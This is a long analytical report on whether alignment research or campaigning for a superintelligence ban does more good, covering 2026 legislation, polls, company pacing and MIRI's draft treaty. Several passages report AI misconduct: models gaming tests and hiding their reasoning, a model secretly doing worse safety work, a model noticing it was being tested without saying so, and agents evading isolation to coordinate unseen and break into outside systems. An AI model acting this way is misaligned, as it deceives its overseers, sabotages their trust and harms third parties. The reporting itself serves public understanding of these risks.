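Richard Ngo, who disclosed that he worked at OpenAI, wrote in a forum post about the debate over a pause that it was not reasonable to regard technical progress on alignment as hopeless. He argued that people have often underestimated how fast scientific knowledge grows and how well it can solve big problems. His examples included flight, nuclear energy and feeding the world. In these cases, he thought, eminent people would have misjudged the difficulty only a few years before success.

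Ngo thought public campaigns for strong governance could be valuable, but he feared a movement whose members assumed the alignment problem was arbitrarily hard and so came to oppose the most productive research available. He compared them to environmentalists who reject nuclear energy because it doesn't solve the "real problem".

One commenter replied that AI capabilities can also advance faster than people expect, and that if capabilities are the easier problem, speeding up science in general is bad news. Ngo answered that nobody knows which problem is easier. Another commenter argued that solving alignment early does no harm, while solving it late could be disastrous, and added that many people were confident that AI timelines were very short, but no one seemed confident that researchers would solve alignment very soon.

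Ngo's examples are a good argument against hopelessness but a weaker one against the claim that alignment research will come too late, because he chose problems that people eventually solved, and most of them had no deadline. He also regretted that charities had promoted malaria bednets over vaccines and other technology, but the first malaria vaccine took more than thirty years to develop.

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 announcement gave a more specific reason for hope. By the commenter's count, perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, which Einstein then dropped. Such work looks odd to outsiders until it produces a result. The commenter wanted more people to develop their own approaches.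 On that view, an organization's research is most valuable when it differs from everyone else's, though nobody can ensure that a breakthrough of this kind arrives by 2028.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Experience with real systems has made some researchers more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

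The optimists have two main reasons. The first is that language models learn from human writing, so they acquire a working grasp of human values, which researchers in 2019 were unsure how to give a machine. The second is that AI has improved gradually, which lets developers make mistakes and correct them. This contradicts Yudkowsky's premise that only one attempt counts. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agrees that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. But he also said that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, likewise think the untested part is overseeing systems smarter than humans.

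By November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, according to an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes their two main concerns. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game the tests, and models increasingly conceal their reasoning. One researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* expected models smarter than their makers to trick them successfully, and said many existing safety schemes would then "go out the window".

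Anonymous sources who speak to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But they also know more about these models than any outsider does, so their alarm is evidence that current methods are falling behind. It doesn't settle whether the next person should work on those methods or campaign for a halt, because some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop.

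Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, has a more detailed record of progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers discovered in 2023 that particular combinations of neurons seemed to correspond to concepts, and many hoped to map whole models this way. Over the next two years, different teams produced different maps of the same model, and using the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could make measurable progress.

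Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted its focus from fully understanding neural networks to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic needs such work to investigate misbehaviour in its current models. The need is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning catch less.

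*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer tools, which turns a model's internal activity into text. One model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activity. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which Claude treated its situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

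MIRI can fairly cite these changes of plan, since two leading teams have turned away from the deep understanding that it thinks alignment requires. But Anthropic was using the translation tool in audits before it published the method, which counts against a blanket claim that research is too slow to be useful.

*How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, offers a guess that the work is about 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time. It proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time as well. The table below is this report's own illustration of what such a guess implies. The technical field grew from about 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and the table assumes that it has always doubled every three years and that every year of work counts equally.

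| Share of the work done now | Years to finish if the field doubles every 3 years | Years to finish if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| 15% | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Even with faster growth, the field would miss OpenAI's target date by years, but it might finish in time if superintelligence came in the early 2030s. In the middle row, where the field doubles every three years, it would have about 4,000 people by the end, so one more person's work this year would bring the finish forward by 1/4,000 of a year, or a little over two hours. A campaigner would match that by delaying superintelligence by the same two hours, compared with the 15 hours that Emrik's rule gives for a field that stays at 600. If Soares is right about slow lines of work, a person whose results others are waiting for could bring the finish forward by months, while most people would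 not bring it forward at all.

### Can AI speed the research up?

All of this assumes that people do alignment research at human speed. OpenAI hopes to change that, and wrote in September that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. In November it published new measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

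Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) points out that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. When OpenAI asked where the main ideas behind its two latest models came from, staff working on safety monitoring credited every idea they named to people. Some of the figures are also less impressive than they sound. OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, which is a poor measure of how much useful research they produced, but Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described the result as more than three days of research output for every day of human work.

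The strongest evidence that AI can do difficult intellectual work comes from mathematics. According to Daily Sabah, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of math problems. These results support Ngo's point that people underrate the growth of knowledge, and they are relevant to alignment because much foundational research is mathematical. They also make timelines look shorter, because they show AI becoming more capable.

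Software can check every step of a proof, an advantage that most alignment research lacks. Nobody has a program that checks whether a superintelligence will stay safe. In foundational research, a correct theorem is of little use if its definitions leave out what makes real systems dangerous, and choosing the definitions takes judgment.

AI did worse in 2026, when Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research. They gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the original authors to review the results, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents had proposed directions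 that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. Automated reviews pointed out many of the faults, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. The companies have also released stronger models since. Still, the agents failed at deciding what to pursue and when to give up, and foundational research consists largely of such decisions.

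If AI did 80% of the work in alignment research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go five times as fast. A tenfold gain would require AI to do 90%. Larsen and colleagues assumed gains of five to ten times, so AI would have to do nearly everything except a small part that needs human judgment. Even with a tenfold gain, work that would take people fifty years would still take five.

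The same agents also speed up capabilities research. If AI made both kinds of research three times as fast, the alignment field would get the same amount of work done before superintelligence as it would have without AI's help. But any work that still depended on human thinking would have only a third of the time. Alignment benefits only if AI speeds it up more than it speeds up capabilities, and OpenAI wrote that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace.

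In principle, AI could also speed up the slow lines of work in Soares's example. MIRI expects a superintelligence to think at least ten thousand times as fast as a human, which would turn 25 years of thought into less than a day. But MIRI considers it unsound to use an unaligned AI to align a superintelligence. Automating this work would therefore depend on a period when AI is good enough to do the hard conceptual work but people can still trust or control it. OpenAI reported in November that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

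MIRI further objects that the companies have published no detailed plan for automating alignment. OpenAI has admitted that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable successors. The lack of a plan is a good reason not to rely on automation, but it is weaker evidence that automation will fail, since human researchers have never had a detailed plan for solving alignment either.

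### What an outside organization's research can add

The companies are expanding the research closest to their own products. OpenAI's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and researchers who moved from other areas. An outside organization that joined this work would have less access to the models and would often get results only a little earlier than the companies would have. It makes more difference on questions where the companies have a stake in the answer. Kirgis and most of the core team behind the agent tests work at Princeton, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute suggested the method.

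Campaigners for a halt have a strong case that alignment research that needs decades will come too late. On current timelines, nearly all the value of a theory that might be ready in the 2040s depends on governments halting AI development, so a person who gives a halt a 5% chance has to discount the work heavily.

The claim that alignment research is too slow is weaker for experiments and monitoring tools that can be in use within a year or two. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with heavy investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. Both researchers and campaigners could help bring about those conditions.

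The tools' value depends on how the danger arrives. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, as Leike and Garriga-Alonso expect, each improvement makes the next model somewhat safer, and another skilled experimenter is worth having even in 2027. If the danger appears suddenly, once an AI can overpower its overseers, tools that work on weaker models may fail when they are needed. MIRI expects sudden danger, and its researchers specialized in the slowest kind of work, so its move away from research was easier to justify than the same move would be at Redwood.

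## Has campaigning brought a halt closer?

MIRI's pessimism about its own research supports campaigning only if campaigning makes a halt more likely. Sceptics do not expect companies and governments to give up something so valuable when a few nonprofits ask them to. There are now nearly four years of evidence on this question.

The evidence concerns four different outcomes. By early December 2026, two had clearly occurred: the public and politicians were paying attention, and legislators had formally proposed bills. Companies had also begun some voluntary pacing on a small scale, but no government had imposed a halt.

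### Two open letters

The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, while Amodei and Altman did not. Researchers who study the present harms of AI, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored existing misuse. No laboratory announced a six-month pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer despite having signed.

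The 2023 open letter brought the idea of a pause to a wide audience but did not bring one about. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models could not deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence drew support from further outside the field. Besides Bannon, the signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

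Campaigners often quote two figures from a poll of American adults that the Future of Life Institute published that month. One is the 64% who would either never allow superhuman AI or allow it only once it is proven safe and controllable. The other is the 5% who favoured fast development without regulation. The poll therefore did not find a majority for a permanent ban, but the 64% fits the statement well, because the statement also left room for development once it was safe. Neither figure measures how much people care about the subject or what they would give up for it.

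Newer polls point in the same direction. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. The questions differ from those asked in 2025, so they can't show whether support has grown. Keeping safety rules is also a much smaller request than a halt.

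A few British politicians took up the prohibition the following winter. In December 2025, a Labour signatory of the statement proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with Britain's AI Security Institute as the regulator (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). In a House of Lords debate the next month, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). The government wasn't ready to do either. In December, the minister Kanishka Narayan had replied to a written question that people must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, and that the institute's role was to build an evidence base.

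### July 2026

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of about 1,200 of its agents. It meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a message board. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, they exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and 700 of them broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organizations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner that left the models with internet access.

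In the same month, AI company employees published their letter about tools for pacing. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July and later gained more. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. People who build these systems publicly admitted that they might need to slow down, but the letter did not commit any of them to doing so.

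### A bill in Westminster

ControlAI had published its *UK ASI Draft Bill* online by May 2026, with a note that supportive lawmakers would soon introduce it in Parliament. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write it. That spring the group also backed an amendment by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, which would have let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported the amendment.

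Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. It defines superintelligence by the threat to the state rather than by intelligence, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralize, displace or get around human authorities. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating such systems in the United Kingdom. It would also let the government monitor and restrict resources that could contribute to building one, and commit the country to seeking an international ban.

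Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, counted more supporters, over 125 parliamentarians, for ControlAI's milder call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

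The letter is better evidence of political support than the bill, because each signatory had to back a ban by name, while a campaign needs only one willing MP to get such a bill introduced. Sobel brought it in under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government up to ten minutes to argue for a bill of their own. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament has little time for them. MPs often use them to raise awareness and put pressure on the government.

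The government refused to support the bill and also rejected the kill switch, a far weaker measure than a ban. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The House of Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached it that day, but the government has not adopted a ban since.

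On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He called for international agreement on four guardrails, none of which is a ban. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

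Burnham also promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The September letter had asked for the same forum, so campaigners can claim some success, though a prime minister so worried about AI might well have used the presidency this way without it. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he hopes to conclude the agreement at a summit on 27–28 November 2027. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is only about four months later.

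### Washington and Beijing

The American bill goes further than the British one. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules.

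According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the new department could adjust each year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

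Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill by name. But the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times), considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Even if it passed, it would bind only the United States, so it would not by itself halt AI development worldwide. Sanders said that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China, and cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union as a precedent.

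President Trump preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. At the same event, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This view makes him unlikely to agree to a halt.

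China's position is less clear. AI safety was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and with encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could help the two governments manage a crisis, but it doesn't limit AI development in either country, and neither government has endorsed a ban.

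The November midterm elections improved the prospects for AI legislation, but not enough for a ban. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where a bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, a procedure a minority can use to block a vote. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
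|---|---|---|---|
| Filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Veto override in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Veto override in the House | 290 | at least 250 | up to 40 |

A popular measure looks able to overcome a filibuster, since several Republican senators already lead on AI safety. Overriding a veto would take a quarter of Republican senators and about a fifth of Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override, and some Democrats would surely oppose a ban. Wiblin, who wants strong rules, and the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, which opposes them, both predict that the veto will keep the most ambitious legislation from becoming law. The Sanders–Casar bill will also lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

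The result wasn't a vote on superintelligence either. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the backlash, and some of the public's concern about AI has causes other than superintelligence. In a recent Associated Press poll, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

Trump's term runs until January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date. Campaigners with short timelines may therefore achieve more by changing the president's mind than by winning many more supporters in Congress, especially since the president would have to negotiate any treaty.

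### How far have companies slowed down?

AI companies can slow development without waiting for Congress, and two have done so a little. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold while the company added new guardrails. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Even six weeks is less than a quarter of the pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

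Anthropic has also begun working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access the companies described, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would turn parts of pacing into law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block unsafe models. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and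 would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The waiting period is the easiest of these to compare with a halt. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which Häggström (2026) calls hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude goes through six more generations after AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Over six generations, 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The longer waits could therefore add roughly the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In practice they would add less, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

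The thresholds might matter more. If the law barred companies from advancing until they met a safety standard, and none could meet it, they would all have to stop until one did. This resembles the October 2025 statement, but it would cover only one country and would depend on who set the standard. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great and careful developers can build AI safely.

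Critics fear that pacing will replace stronger measures. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that companies might continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", since nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI liked many of Amodei's proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. The only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

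Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that slowing the path to superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. If so, campaigners cannot count a slowdown as partial success. Even if a slowdown does improve the outlook, ordinary safety advocates might achieve one without calling for a halt.

### Who or what caused the change?

ControlAI's contribution is clearest in Britain, where it wrote the bill to ban superintelligence and published the parliamentarians' letter. Other politicians had called for a prohibition, but Parliament would probably not have had a bill in September if nobody had drafted one by the spring.

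ControlAI's part in the American bill is less certain. Miotti writes that ControlAI had shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties over the preceding months. This may have influenced Sanders and Casar, but circulating a draft doesn't prove that they used it. The two texts also differ on an important point, since ControlAI's would leave other AI development alone and theirs would pause advanced AI in general. Sanders was already interested in AI companies, having introduced legislation in June, before the Hugging Face incident, to finance a sovereign wealth fund with a one-time tax on their stock.

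Campaigners seem to have had less to do with Amodei's change of mind. He gave two reasons, neither of them a campaign. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown a large group of agents acting together against targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

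Insiders added to the pressure. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, Anderson Morris reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the week before Amodei's essay and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly confirmed that colleagues took the possibility of human extinction seriously. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei repeated Coxon's assessment point by point without naming him, and differed only on what to do about it.

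After Hubinger's statement, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and urged the United Nations to intervene. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports Jones's argument that governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. Coxon resigned in the same week that Sobel introduced his bill. The bill's text was already months old, so the resignation can't have prompted it, but it probably helped the bill get attention.

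Earlier communication work, including MIRI's years of building a community around such risks, may be partly why insiders are alarmed. If so, campaigning deserves more credit than the events of 2026 alone suggest. But that work was done more than a decade ago, so it is weak evidence about what one more campaigner could achieve in 2027.

### Do warning shots do the work?

The order of events supports a sceptical view of campaigning. Campaigners had asked for a prohibition since at least October 2025, but they persuaded only the occasional peer or MP, and governments replied politely without changing policy. Then AI agents attacked a real company. Within about two months, there were ban bills in both countries, and the head of a leading AI company had called for a slowdown. More capable systems would have caused such an incident sooner or later, and politicians would have reacted without a campaign.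 On this view, campaigners mainly influence the wording of the first bills.

The reply is that governments learn from an incident that something is wrong, but not what to do about it. Officials in a hurry turn to existing proposals and people they already know. Da Rui and Fournes argued that the opportunity to act passes quickly, which makes preparation more valuable. ControlAI could exploit the Hugging Face incident in September because it had a lawyer-drafted bill and an MP it had worked with before. Miotti described the outcry over Coxon's resignation as a prime opportunity to start on an international prohibition, and Sobel called recent events "an early warning shot".

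Both sides can therefore agree that a halt probably needs a warning shot. What they dispute is how much preparation adds. Let w be the chance of a warning shot serious enough to make governments consider a halt. Let q₁ be the chance that they then impose one if campaigners have prepared for it, and q₀ the chance if they have not. If there is no prospect of a halt without such an incident, campaigning raises the overall chance of a halt by

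a = w(q₁ − q₀)

The sceptics think q₁ and q₀ are nearly equal. Suppose instead that w is 50% and one unit of campaigning raises the chance of a halt after a warning shot by 0.2 percentage points. Then a is 0.001, as in the earlier comparison between the pessimist and the optimist. If w is only 10%, a falls to 0.0002, and campaigning is worth 0.0001 to the pessimist, less than half as much as research. These numbers are again only illustrative, but the dependence on w is a problem for MIRI. The more suddenly an organization expects AI to become dangerous, the fewer warning shots it should expect, and the less this kind of preparation is worth.

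July's incident shows that warning shots happen, but it also suggests that an incident has to be far worse to bring about a halt. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and governments responded with guardrails and an accord.

The dates on which parliamentarians joined ControlAI's appeals could help settle part of the dispute. A steady rise before July would favour the campaigners, while a sudden jump afterwards would favour the sceptics. The apparent jump from 11 supporters to more than 70 is not a like-for-like comparison, because the first number counts only MPs who backed the kill switch and the second includes peers and concerns a ban.

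ControlAI could learn more about the effect of its briefings by comparing parliamentarians it met just before the incident with those who had agreed to a meeting but were still waiting. Comparing those who accepted a meeting with those who refused would exaggerate the effect, because those who accept are probably more sympathetic already. If the briefed members signed the September letter much more often than those still waiting, the briefings mattered.

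Another possibility is to compare countries, because news of the incident also reached places without campaigners. If lawmakers there proposed similar bans without contact with any campaign, that would support the sceptics. ControlAI was already approaching lawmakers in Britain and the United States when bills were proposed there, which fits the campaigners' account. But the group may have chosen those countries because their politicians were receptive, and most of the leading AI companies operate there.

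The most useful test is how governments respond to the next incident, and Britain has already had a small one. In November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The government is treating it as AI-enabled, although investigators have not established who was responsible. Dozens of parliamentarians had endorsed a ban bill, but Burnham relied instead on the AI Security Institute, which had briefed him on the growing risks and will now publish standards for other countries to discuss.

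Companies also prepare proposals, and Anthropic put its draft law before American legislators within about three months of the Hugging Face incident. The campaigners are probably right that prepared proposals shape what follows a crisis, but so far governments have chosen proposals from others. An organization that wants a halt therefore has more reason to win the trust of the officials who will advise a president or prime minister in the next crisis than to draft another ban.

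## What would a halt be worth, and what would it need from research?

Persuading a president's advisers to recommend a halt does good only if the halt leaves the world safer than it would otherwise have been. This difference in safety is t − s in the earlier comparison. People who want the same treaty can disagree about how large the difference is, because it depends on how long the halt lasts and how people use the time.

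### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's technical governance team wrote the sample treaty that MIRI promotes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries would join. The two would form its executive council, and either could veto the technical body that coordinates the controls. The coalition has to become global because partial stops don't last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to stop but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third party would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

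The treaty limits training runs by the number of computing operations they use.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an official list |
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

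The main limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Companies could keep running their existing models.

Enforcement relies on AI chips being expensive and specialized. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips through supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check how their owners were using them. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a large secret training run on unmonitored hardware would be very slow.

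The treaty would also restrict research on AI algorithms, which its drafters dislike but consider unavoidable. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. After four more years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ now, and eventually even home computers would be a concern for inspectors. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

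Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that centralizes chips and tracks researchers. They reply that the current course is more dangerous, because as few as one to ten people could control an aligned superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power. They would reduce the risk of abuse through multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

This reply will not persuade someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well. Belrose (2023) opposes even a global pause that works, because she thinks enforcing it would take something close to a world government. In the discussion under her essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, she put the chance of tyranny after a successful global pause at roughly 30–40%, and the risk of extinction from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. On those numbers t is lower than s, so the more a campaign succeeds,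 the more harm it does. MIRI's draft relies on national governments and inspections, as nuclear treaties do, and Belrose thought it possible but unlikely that an ordinary treaty would be enough.

### Why MIRI wants more than a few years

The draft sets no end date. It suggests that governments lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years, experts agree on which methods would work for superintelligence, and a cautious project under global monitoring is ready to proceed. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it later. They also expect governments to need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, even if alignment is easy.

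They consider whether AI could do the alignment research quickly enough for a short pause to suffice. They write that this might work if the field were far more cautious than it is today. But the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on.

In an earlier agenda from the same team, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider an even longer halt. They write that it should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". They catalogue about 400 research questions but mostly leave the question of what to do during a long halt for later, when they expect many more people to be working on it. One of their suggestions is an international scientific project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would develop advanced AI slowly. They list "not a complete strategy"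 among the drawbacks of their preferred scenario.

If a halt lasts for decades, the field can sensibly wait until it begins to decide what to do with it. But if the halt lasts two years and the field takes a year to decide, it would waste half the time.

### Would alignment research stall?

Belrose also doubts that researchers would get much done during a pause. Engineers seldom get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they build it, see how it fails and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited alignment researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She also thought that alignment and capabilities research were almost inseparable. For example, training on human feedback turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants, which made them both safer and more useful.

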